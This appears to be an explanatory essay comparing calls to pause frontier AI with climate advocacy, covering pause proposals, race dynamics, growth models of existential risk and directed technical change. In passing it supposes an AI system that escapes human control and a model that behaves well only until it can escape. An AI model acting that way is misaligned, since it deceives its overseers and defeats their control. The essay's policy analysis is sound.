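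Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, conclude that society should spend a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. They also conclude that if some risk remains, society might do best to forgo AI that can replace all human labour. Forgoing it is no longer the best choice if wellbeing can rise without limit, much as in Jones's top row, but the case for spending on safety still holds.

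### What advocates ask for

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives, including Acemoglu, signed a letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* found no sign that anyone had paused. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter, went further with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

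One objection to a pause of fixed length is that progress may jump when it ends. Suppose a two-year pause stops companies from training larger models but not from buying chips, and their computing power triples each year. The first model after the pause could use nine times as much computing power as the last one before it, and nobody would have studied models of the sizes in between. Grace records a related argument, that faster work now makes for smoother progress later. The risk of a jump is a good reason not to let a pause simply expire. An adaptive speed limit could avoid the jump if the regulator raised the cap in small steps.

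The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, combines a ban with a pause. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would:

- forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence
- pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models
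- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for people and the "corporate death penalty" for companies
- commit the United States to seeking a ban worldwide

The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The permanent ban could therefore cover systems that many people would call only human-level. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described support for the bill in Congress as unclear, and the bill has not become law.

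Amodei's November proposals are milder. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. One is a speed limit on self-improvement. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Regulators could also block models that crossed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Anthropic has meanwhile delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

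On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor its models. They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

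Both plans resemble an adaptive speed limit, since the cap changes with the evidence. But Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee depends on a regulator that puts society first, while OpenAI would have companies agree on the standards. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal does not specify what the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

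Some of the people most afraid of AI find all this too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and argues that the company encourages others to race by building frontier models to set an example.

### If rivals keep going

The most common objection to slowing AI, and one Amodei used to make, is that somebody else will carry on. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and he saw no way to make them stop.

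By September Amodei favoured a slowdown, provided that China did not overtake the United States and its allies. To keep them ahead, he wants restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and better protection against model theft. A country that is a year ahead can spend up to a year on safety without falling behind. Slowing China would leave more time for safety but make an agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto reported in September, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that President Trump had rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping had called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook".

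Companies within one country face a similar problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. A firm that spends more on safety is less likely to reach AGI first. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off from reaching AGI.

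In that situation, a voluntary pause by one company achieves little, but a rule that binds all companies could leave each of them better off. The race objection is therefore much stronger against slowing alone than against slowing together. Getting companies to act together is difficult. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards, and it says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Competition law can also be an obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products may look like a cartel. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises companies on how to avoid this. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination will need government support.

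### What the same people want faster

A slowdown that everyone joins needs a way to catch cheating, so its supporters want faster progress on verification. In Amodei's plan, outside reviewers would have access like an employee's to check whether each company trains and tests its models as it claims. A treaty between countries would need similar checks, and probably also a way to detect large training runs in secret data centres.

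Supporters of a slowdown also want more alignment research and better defences. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and plans to add more than 100 others, including leaders of its capabilities work. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Growiec and Prettner consider current global spending on AI safety alarmingly low.

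Speeding up safety sometimes means speeding up capabilities too. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and a company may use the resulting profits to train a larger model. Amodei's waiting period would also depend on separating the two, because someone would have to decide which uses of a new model counted as safety work.

Climate advocates have less need to wait for evidence, because the main danger they fight comes from an established technology. People have burned coal, oil and gas on a large scale for more than a century, and scientists understand the main effects well. Waiting another year would teach them little about whether fossil fuels are harmful, and carbon dioxide would keep accumulating. People can avoid an irreversible step in AI by not building something, whereas with climate change they take one each year by carrying on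 as usual, and they need new technology to stop. Someone who wants to avoid irreversible harm can therefore favour slower frontier AI and faster solar power for the same reason.

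## What growth models say about speeding up everything

If all technology moved at a single speed, climate advocates and AI-risk advocates would have to agree on that speed or fight over it. Some economists have tried to work out which speed would be safest. The most detailed attempt is a model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who revised their December 2024 version in December 2025. They ask whether sector-neutral acceleration, in which all technologies speed up in equal proportion, makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely over the whole future.

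The effect of speeding up everything depends on whether the danger is a state risk or a transition risk. Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk, since they could cause a catastrophe in any year, even if nobody invents anything new. Switching on an AI system that might escape human control poses a transition risk, which ends once the transition is over. Faster progress shortens the time people live with a state risk, but they still have to go through each transition, perhaps with less time to prepare.

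### Adding up risk by level of technology

The hazard rate, δ, is the probability of catastrophe per year. Adding it up over all future years gives the cumulative risk, X, and the chance that humanity never suffers a catastrophe is e^−X. In the simplest version of the model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. The sum can then run over levels of technology instead of years:

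X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

Here Ȧ is the speed at which technology moves through level A. The hazard at each level is divided by Ȧ because a world that moves twice as fast spends half as long at that level.

Suppose the hazard is 0.2% a year for the next 50 years and then drops to zero because technology has made the world safe. Cumulative risk is 0.002 × 50 = 0.1, and the chance of survival is e^−0.1, or 90.5%. If all technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 25 years, cumulative risk is 0.05 and the chance of survival is 95.1%.

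Acceleration lowers total risk even if the hazard rises before it falls. It makes the next decade more dangerous because the worst levels arrive sooner, but the world spends less time at each level.

Standing still is the worst choice in this version. If the hazard stays at 0.2% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting 500 years and a 14% chance of lasting 1,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation of the 20th century again. If this happened enough times, a catastrophe would be almost certain.

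All this assumes that technology eventually makes the world safe. If the hazard never falls far enough, a catastrophe eventually happens at any speed, so acceleration cannot make it more likely, but it can make it happen earlier. If faster progress raised a permanent hazard from 0.1% a year to 1%, the expected wait would shrink from 1,000 years to 100. Someone who cared only about whether humanity lasts forever would be indifferent to that change, but people alive today would not be. In their conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accordingly treat concern for the short term as a possible reason to slow technology down.

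The result also holds only if the gain lasts. If a boom takes the world to a more dangerous level for a few years and a slump then returns it to the old path, the boom adds risk without bringing safety closer.

### When haste adds to the danger

Aschenbrenner shared a first draft of this work in a forum post, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), and one reader compared the problem to choosing between walking and running in the rain. Running keeps your head drier because you spend less time outside, and faster progress reduces state risk in the same way. But you also run into the drops in front of you, and how many you hit depends on the distance you cover. Some transition risks are similar, because if each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster, faster progress only changes when people take that chance.

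Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for other possibilities with a parameter called ζ (zeta). During a transition, the danger per year is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the length of the transition, so the total danger is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1. If ζ is 1, the total danger is the same at any speed, as in Jones's model of AI. If ζ is below 1, going faster reduces the total danger. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total danger.

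If the earlier example also includes a one-off transition risk of 5% that does not depend on speed, doubling the speed still raises the chance of survival from 86.0% to 90.4%. But if doubling the speed gives people half as long to prepare and raises the one-off risk to 10%, the chance of survival falls from 86.0% to 85.6%, because the added risk slightly outweighs the benefit of spending less time in danger.

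The table extends the example to other speeds. The one-off risk rises and falls in proportion to speed.

| Speed of all technology | Survival with no transition risk | With a one-off risk of 5% at present speed | With a one-off risk of 20% at present speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of present speed | 67.0% | 66.2% | 63.7% |
| Half of present speed | 81.9% | 79.8% | 73.7% |
| Present speed | 90.5% | 86.0% | 72.4% |
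| Twice present speed | 95.1% | 85.6% | 57.1% |
| Four times present speed | 97.5% | 78.0% | 19.5% |

The safest speed is about 1.4 times the present speed if the one-off risk is 5%, and about two-thirds of it if the risk is 20%.

In the abstract of the 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter article, the safest rate can be finite if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM takes this to mean that slowing down usually makes civilisation more likely to fail. That does not follow, because a safest rate of two-thirds the present one would be positive and still require a drastic slowdown.

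Faster, Please! makes a similar mistake about AI. It argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less exposure to AI risks. This treats the danger of AI as a state risk. The argument would be correct if AI were about equally dangerous in each year of its development and haste made no step riskier, but many AI-risk advocates fear that haste will make the steps riskier.

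### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a wealth effect to explain why the hazard would eventually fall, though they admit that expecting a fall looks naive if technology has made the world more dangerous so far. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. In an earlier essay for Works in Progress, *Securing posterity*, Aschenbrenner points out that people will now sacrifice much more to prevent deaths than people would a hundred years ago.

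In the model, technology sets the most that society could consume, and a planner chooses the share, x, that it does consume. The rest goes on safety, either through spending on things like pandemic detection or through bans on risky kinds of production. The hazard rate is proportional to

A^α × x^β

where α measures how much technology adds to danger and β how much sacrifice reduces it. In the main illustration α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles, so does the hazard. But if society keeps its old level of consumption and spends all the new wealth on safety, x halves, the hazard falls by a factor of four for that reason, and the net effect is to halve it.

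A poor society sets x at 1 and accepts the danger. Once it is rich enough, it starts to cut x, and the hazard eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall in the hazard an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises and then falls as a country gets richer. The hazard falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of long-term survival only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is greater than 1.

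In their simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today, rises for about another 25 years and then declines. Humanity's overall chance of survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in all technology would remove ten years of hazard and raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

The hazard falls very slowly after its peak, eventually by only 0.4% a year with the model's figures. More than nine-tenths of the cumulative risk comes after the peak, spread over centuries. A reader of Aschenbrenner's 2019 post objected that people who worry about AI usually think in terms of 20 to 100 years. If AI determines humanity's future within that time, humanity never gets the safety that wealth would have bought later.

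The wealth effect can also help with transition risk, because a planner who sees more danger per year sacrifices more to reduce it. Once the planner has started cutting x, acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 3 when β and γ are both 2. Until then, the threshold is still 1. The higher threshold also depends on safety measures that cover several experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new viruses does this, but safety equipment doesn't, since every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their formula exaggerates this advantage. In AI, a good alignment technique might protect many models, but outside reviewers would have to examine each company's training runs separately.

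### The comparison with The Limits to Growth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's comparison of calls for an AI pause with *The Limits to Growth* is partly fair, since both advocate giving up some growth to avoid a catastrophe. But the 1972 report covered the whole material economy, including population, industry, food, resources and pollution, while the 2023 letter calling for a pause covered only AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its signatories could want everything else to continue at full speed, so the model-based warning about slowing all technology does not apply to them unless all technologies have to speed up or slow down together.

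The model also conflicts less with the 1972 report than the comparison suggests. In the long run of the simulation, technology would allow consumption to grow by 2% a year, but the planner lets it grow by only 0.8% and spends an ever larger share of potential consumption on safety. After a century at those rates, the share of potential consumption that people actually consume would fall to about 30% of its starting level. Faster technology is safe in this model largely because of this growing restraint.

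Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore stress that they are not arguing against regulation. They say that some readers might take Andreessen's manifesto to oppose strict limits in general, and that nothing in their own paper supports such opposition.

### Safety on its own schedule

The model fails most clearly when technology speeds up and safety does not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor. The safety factor shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², where t is years from now, and nothing can speed this up. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, so a larger k means faster progress.

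Suppose the hazard starts at 5% a year. Cumulative risk is then 0.05/(1 − k) as long as k is below 1. Humanity's chance of survival is 90.5% at k = 0.5, 77.9% at k = 0.8, and zero if k is 1 or more. Laws and treaties are the obvious candidates for the slow-moving factor, since better laboratory equipment does not help legislatures pass bills faster.

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, imagines a philanthropist who pays for reforms that speed up academic science. One of the discoveries that arrive early lets terrorists engineer viruses. If AI companies, which the reforms barely affect, were about to produce a defence, the grants would have brought forward the weapon but not the defence.

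Clancy mainly compares the ordinary benefits of science with the danger of engineered pandemics. In Clancy's preferred calculation, an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. Leaving aside the risk that civilisation ends, faster science would therefore be worthwhile unless the new dangers killed more than about 0.15% of the world's population, or about 12 million people, each year. The best forecasts Clancy could find are far lower.

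These forecasts come from a tournament in which 170 people, half of them experts on the risks and half superforecasters (people with a good record at short-term forecasting), debated for months. By the end, the typical superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, and the typical expert gave about 10%. The two groups were much further apart on extinction, where Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do.

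Whether to accelerate science depends largely on this disagreement. If the experts are right and the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present human welfare, then under one version of Clancy's model it is better not to accelerate science. If the superforecasters are right, only somebody who placed an enormous value on the distant future would oppose accelerating it. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Nobody can check either group's forecasts of human extinction against past cases, because there are none.

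Clancy leaves AI risk out of the calculation, on the grounds that companies outside academic science now drive AI. So Clancy does not treat progress as having one speed either. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Clancy quotes, came close to doing so in 1955, when he wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He thought any separation might last about half a decade, but Clancy points out that a few years could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society.

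### Would anybody buy the safety?

The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model acts for the whole world. In a comment that another reader quoted under Aschenbrenner's post, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that this assumes away "approximately all of the problem". A single planner would never have built nuclear arsenals and would have spent far more on renewable energy research. Real governments compete with one another, and each bears only a fraction of the harm it risks causing.

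A country with 5% of the world's people that counted only the harm to its own population would value safety at a twentieth of its value to the world. With the figures in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, a world made up of such countries would face about 11 times the hazard at any given level of technology. Faster growth would still shorten the dangerous period, because even selfish countries would choose more safety as they got richer. But Shulman objects that fear of falling behind a rival can make a country take risks no matter how rich it is. In that case, growth may not improve safety at all.

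The philosopher David Thorstad shares the doubt about a world planner. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad also criticises Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the model, in which danger came from consumption. That assumption suits climate change, because people emit carbon dioxide by producing and consuming things, but not AI or engineered pathogens, where the danger grows with what people know how to make. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it.

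Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model survives Thorstad's criticism. They are right about the source of danger, since the hazard now depends directly on technology, but they have no similar answer to his criticism on policy. They cite research by Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who found that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes even by conventional standards, and they concede that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result. They still think a general slowdown would be safer only if the policy failure were severe and lasting.

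Clancy finds some evidence for the wealth effect. In rich countries, health takes up a growing share of both research and spending, and companies spend much more on complying with safety and environmental rules than they did in 1970. Clancy also cites the rise in research on alternative energy, but the energy evidence is mixed, because public energy research in the IEA's member countries has fallen to half the share of GDP it had after the oil shocks. And people who spend more on their own health may not spend more to protect the whole world.

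### Where climate change fits

Climate change is partly a state risk. As long as the world runs on fossil fuels, every year adds about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, so getting through the fossil fuel era sooner would mean less warming. If technology and the economy stayed as they are now, a century of unchanged emissions would warm the world by about another 1.8°C, and the warming would continue after that.

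But balanced growth also speeds up polluting production. Suppose economic output grows by 3% a year while emissions per unit of output fall by 5%. Emissions then fall by about 2% a year from 40 billion tonnes a year and eventually add up to 40/0.02 = 2,000 billion tonnes, enough for 0.9°C of warming. If both rates double, emissions fall by about 4% a year, which halves the total to 1,000 billion tonnes and the warming to 0.45°C.

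Suppose instead that output grows by 6% a year but emissions per unit of output still fall by only 5%. Emissions then rise by about 1% a year, and warming continues without limit until something changes. This is the climate version of the fixed safety schedule. It is a realistic worry because power lines have to wait for permits, and a steelworks built last year may run for decades however quickly engineers invent a cleaner one.

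Energy emissions rose slightly in 2025, so output was growing a little faster than emissions per unit of output were falling. Doubling both rates would make emissions rise slightly faster at first. The benefit would come later, once clean technology cut emissions per unit faster than output grew.

Two features of climate change do not fit the model well. First, some emissions depend on how much people build, so building a new city twice as fast does not reduce the emissions from making its cement. Second, carbon dioxide stays in the air, so a world that had rushed through the coal age would still be warm afterwards, whereas in the model the danger of a level of technology disappears when the world moves past it.

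The models count only existential catastrophes, so they leave out most of what climate advocates want to prevent, such as deadly heat and lost harvests. Thorstad considers extinction a possibility at 10 to 20°C of warming, far above the 2.9°C that the IEA projects for 2100 under existing policies, and thinks growing wealth may well prevent such extremes. But Thorstad also reports wide agreement that growing wealth will not act fast enough to prevent irresponsible levels of environmental harm.

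### What the models imply for each cause

If all technologies speed up or slow down together, these models produce a conflict, because faster progress usually helps the climate but may not help AI safety. Delaying all technology by one year would add a little under 0.02°C of warming. At Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard rate of 0.1% a year, it would also add a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe. To make humanity safer overall, the delay would have to reduce the transition risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points.

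That is a low bar for anyone who puts the risk from AI at around 10% and expects people to use the time well. It is lower than the half a percentage point implied by Jones's figures on the lives that AI might save. So the danger of staying longer in the present state of technology is a weaker objection to a pause than the deaths from diseases that AI could have cured. But a pause during which nobody prepared would add risk with no benefit.

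How much a general slowdown would help depends on how much danger comes from things that already exist. In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's post, the reader who had raised the rain comparison cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk from human activity over the next 100 years at about 19%. The reader estimated that this might fall to between 0.3% and 4% if growth stopped now. Trammell guessed in reply that nuclear stockpiles and the existing instability of the climate account for most of the present hazard, so halting growth might reduce it from, say, 1% a century to 0.8%. The two sets of numbers are compatible because Trammell was estimating only the present hazard. Ord's figure, which matters more to an AI-risk advocate, covers a century in which people keep inventing dangerous things.

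The models give climate advocates a good argument against technological stagnation but a poor one for speeding up AI. Acceleration helps the climate only if clean technology keeps up with output. It would not keep up if data centres were built faster than the wind farms needed to power them.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner recommend targeted measures against risk that do little to slow broad technological progress. A pause on frontier AI might be one such measure. If a one-year pause delayed clean energy by a tenth of a year, it would add less than 0.002°C of warming.

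## Steering the direction of technology instead of its overall speed

People who want more solar panels and fewer frontier AI models can argue that their positions are consistent, because they want to speed up technologies that reduce danger and slow down those that increase it. If the order in which technologies arrive matters more than how fast they all advance, most of the conflict between climate advocacy and AI-risk advocacy disappears.

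Suppose researchers are six years away from an AI system that could escape human control and ten years away from a reliable way of controlling it. Speeding up or slowing down all research equally would still leave the dangerous system arriving first. The system would arrive in three years and the control method in five if all research went twice as fast, or in 12 and 20 years if it went half as fast. To reverse the order, people would have to slow work on the system to less than 60% of its present speed, speed up work on control by more than two-thirds, or do some of each. Slowing work on the system would also delay any good it might do, while speeding up work on control costs money and needs researchers who may not exist yet.

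### From nanobots to solar panels

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this approach differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought people could influence how fast each technology developed, and perhaps which came first. For instance, he wanted vaccines, sensors and protective gear to arrive before biological weapons spread. He doubted that bans would work, because somebody would probably develop any technology that could make a lot of money. An imperfect ban might be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single violation of a ban on tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal.

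Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, considers this too dismissive of bans. A lock is worth having even if it will not stop a determined burglar. Likewise, a restriction on frontier AI that some developers evade could still give safety research more time, which is most of what supporters of a pause want.

In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to hurry, because people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and it could help them with other dangers, such as those from nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify it that way. So people can agree that society should steer the direction of technology and still disagree about whether to speed up or slow down AI.

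*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests delaying AI for as long as another year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by more than other new technologies add in that year. If the first year of delay lowers the risk from AI by 1 percentage point, each further year achieves 20% less than the one before, and other technologies add 0.1 points a year, the delay should last 11 years. Someone who thought alignment research was achieving almost nothing would hurry, as Bostrom once recommended.

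In 2022, Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for governments and funders, using climate policy as their model for AI and synthetic biology. They look at how technologies affect one another's risks, whereas earlier efforts to make innovation responsible had mostly dealt with one technology at a time. They think the approach can still help when a harmful technology is already widespread, as coal was long before solar power became cheap. They published a peer-reviewed version as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

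AI-risk advocates who want to copy climate policy can find a much stronger precedent for promoting safer technology than for restraining dangerous technology. Subsidies and mass production made solar panels cheap, but carbon dioxide emissions from energy still rose slightly in 2025.

### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Sandbrink and colleagues sort risk-reducing technologies by how they deal with the risky one.

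| Type | How it reduces risk | Climate example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Modifies the risky technology | Carbon capture at a coal power station | Alignment techniques |
| Defensive technology | Limits the damage without changing the risky technology | Sea walls | Tools that find and fix software flaws before AI agents exploit them |
| Substitute technology | Delivers the same benefit with less risk | Solar power | A specialised weather model in place of a general-purpose one |

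Carbon capture and sea walls let people keep burning coal, while solar panels reduce demand for it. Climate advocates therefore tend to prefer substitutes such as solar. AI-risk advocates work mostly on safety and defence, which do not replace frontier AI.

Safety technologies often disappoint when added late. Anders Sandberg, one of Sandbrink's co-authors, gives an example in the chapter *Differential Technology Development*. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that required a code. The armed forces resented the locks and took many years to adopt them fully, and someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. An AI company that adds safeguards only after training a model may have similar trouble.

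Substitutes can bring new risks. *The low-carbon risk society* (2024) lists 12 ways in which solar energy replaces one risk with another, and 12 each for electric cars and energy-saving building renovation. These risks should be managed, but they hardly make solar power as dangerous as coal.

Sandberg also explains why it may be easier to start a good technology than to stop a bad one. Suppose 20 laboratories could each build something dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one goes ahead. Likewise, if 20 funders independently consider a valuable safety project and each has only a 10% chance of seeing its merit, there is an 88% chance that at least one pays for it.

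Some people therefore concentrate on speeding up particular technologies. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes an effort to speed up AI applications that improve safety without slowing any others. Forethought compares this to "def/acc" (defensive acceleration), an idea that *Beyond Defensive Technology* credits to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. AI-risk advocates would have no disagreement with climate advocates about pace if this were all they asked for, but PauseAI, Amodei and OpenAI all want limits on frontier AI as well.

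### Does AI have a substitute?

Coal has a substitute because hardly anyone wants coal for its own sake. A factory owner wants electricity, which a wind farm can supply as well as a coal power station, provided the grid copes with calm days. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily buyers switch between the two kinds of energy. If it is 2, a 1% fall in the price of clean energy relative to dirty energy raises its relative use by about 2%. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) reports estimates between 2 and 3 for energy overall and above 3 for electricity.

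Frontier AI is harder to replace because customers buy it for its generality. A weather service or a grid operator can use specialised AI and lose little, but a company that wants one system to write software, answer customers and plan experiments has no safer system that can do all three. It could hire people, which costs more, or buy a separate tool for each job and pay somebody to connect them.

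The lack of a substitute may matter most to armed forces. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. If advanced AI offers a military advantage that nothing else can match, a treaty to restrict it looks less likely. However, there are not many comparable cases, and few involved a weapon that its makers feared they could not control.

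AI therefore has substitutes in many particular uses, but nothing yet replaces the breadth of ability that makes frontier models valuable. Climate advocates can offer people the same electricity from a safer source, whereas supporters of an AI pause have to ask people to go without some of AI's benefits, at least for a while. Exempting specialised AI would reduce that sacrifice.

### How a temporary policy can redirect research for good

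Even if a good substitute is possible, researchers may not work on it. Directed technical change is the branch of economics that models how prices, policy and past research determine which technologies people improve. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues applied it to clean and dirty production in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012).

In the model, researchers choose each year whether to improve clean or dirty energy technology, depending on which they expect to be more profitable. If most power stations burn coal, an improved part for coal power stations has a large market, and its inventor can start from a technology that already works well. The less advanced technology's one advantage is that its output sells at a higher price. When clean and dirty energy are close substitutes, the larger market outweighs the higher price, so researchers choose whichever technology is ahead.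 Dirty energy starts ahead, so without intervention its lead grows every year.

A simplified version of the formula in Dechezleprêtre and Hémous shows how policy can change this. Assume an elasticity of 2.5, a labour share of two-thirds in energy production, and research that is equally difficult in both fields. The profit from clean research, as a multiple of the profit from dirty research, is then

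R = (1 + q) × (1 + t)^2.5 × C / D

where C and D are the productivity of clean and dirty technology, q is the subsidy for clean research and t is the tax on dirty energy. If R is above 1, all researchers work on clean energy. If R is below 1, they all work on dirty energy.

Suppose clean technology starts half as productive as dirty technology, and whichever one researchers choose improves by 5% a year. With no policy, R starts at 0.5, so everyone works on dirty energy and R falls to 0.31 after ten years. If the government instead taxes dirty energy at 20%, R rises from 0.5 to 0.79, and a 30% subsidy for clean research lifts it to 1.03, so all the researchers switch to clean energy. After a little over 14 years, clean technology has caught up, and R stays above 1 even if the government ends both measures. Researchers will then go on improving clean energy, though a government that wants to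 cut emissions quickly might keep the tax.

In this model, if the government waits ten years, the smallest subsidy that works alongside the 20% tax rises from 27% to 107%, and clean technology takes 24 years to catch up instead of 14. It then overtakes dirty technology 34 years from now, 20 years later than it would have without the delay. Economic growth is also slow during the catch-up period, because researchers are improving the less productive technology.

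Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues find that the best policy combines a carbon tax with a research subsidy. The tax makes polluters pay for the damage they do. The subsidy is necessary because inventors earn nothing from later inventions that build on their work. Much of the value of a better solar panel lies in the even better panels that other people will develop from it. An improvement to gas power stations has less of this value if the world is going to stop building them.

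There is good evidence that prices can redirect research. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe the evidence for energy and carbon prices as unambiguous. In one model they review, the carbon tax needed to cut emissions by 30% in 20 years can be 19.2% lower if innovators respond to it than if they do not.

The claim that a temporary policy is enough is less certain. It fails if clean and dirty energy are poor substitutes, because better clean technology can then raise demand for dirty energy too. The model also assumes a fixed number of researchers, so moving some from dirty to clean energy speeds up one field and slows the other, rather than changing the pace of all technology together. In practice, subsidies can also attract new people into research.

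### Why alignment may need permanent support

Solar power competes with coal, but alignment research makes frontier AI itself safer and often more useful, so it is more like fuel economy in cars. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous explain that when two technologies work together and neither can replace the other, as with energy and machinery, researchers tend to work on whichever is scarcer or further behind. Energy-saving research took off after the oil shocks of the 1970s, but if energy stops getting more expensive, researchers eventually go back to saving labour.

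If this applies to AI, companies will do more alignment research when they lose customers over unreliable models, but a temporary subsidy will not permanently change their priorities. Governments would have to keep up the pressure for as long as capabilities advance. The comparison also assumes that customers notice the problem. Drivers notice the price of petrol every time they fill up, but customers may be satisfied with a model that behaves well only until it has a chance to escape.

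A more efficient petrol engine cuts emissions per kilometre but makes driving cheaper, so total emissions can rise or fall. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous call such improvements "grey" innovations. Better alignment could similarly lower the risk from each AI system but lead companies to give more systems more power.

The same research is somewhat encouraging for countries that act alone. When one country taxes carbon, part of its dirty production may move abroad, and foreign researchers may then improve dirty technology for that larger market. But a country that subsidises clean research can reduce emissions abroad as well, if foreigners adopt its inventions or leave that industry to it. AI may be similar. A country that restricts its own companies risks helping its rivals, but if it publishes an alignment method, every country can use it to make its models safer.

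### What the market gets wrong

In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) applies one framework to energy, health care and automation. He takes a position between leaving the direction of research to the market and having governments choose the winners. He thinks companies and scientists are best at experimenting, but that the incentives they respond to can be wrong in predictable ways.

He discusses several causes, including fashion among scientists and a lack of diversity in research, but concentrates on two that economists can measure. One is harm the seller does not pay for, such as the damage from carbon emissions. The other is the markup, the gap between a product's price and the cost of making it. High markups attract too much research. In health care, late-stage treatments seem to have higher markups than prevention. One melanoma drug went on sale in 2011 at $120,000 for four doses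 and extended life by about four months.

Companies can have too strong an incentive to automate, because a wage can be higher than the true cost to society of employing someone. A worker might earn $30 an hour when the next-best use of their time is worth only $20. If a machine can do the same job for $25, the company saves $5 an hour by buying it, but society loses $5. Companies then demand too much automation, and researchers supply it.

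To estimate the size of these distortions, Acemoglu reanalysed data from three earlier studies, on industrial automation, medical research and car technology. For each, he estimated how easily one kind of technology can replace another and how much past progress in a field helps later progress there. He added rough figures for markups and for the costs and benefits to society. He found that the distortions are substantial in all three areas and that correcting them could make people considerably better off. He calls the evidence suggestive, which seems right, since the results depend on putting a price on things like pollution and unemployment.

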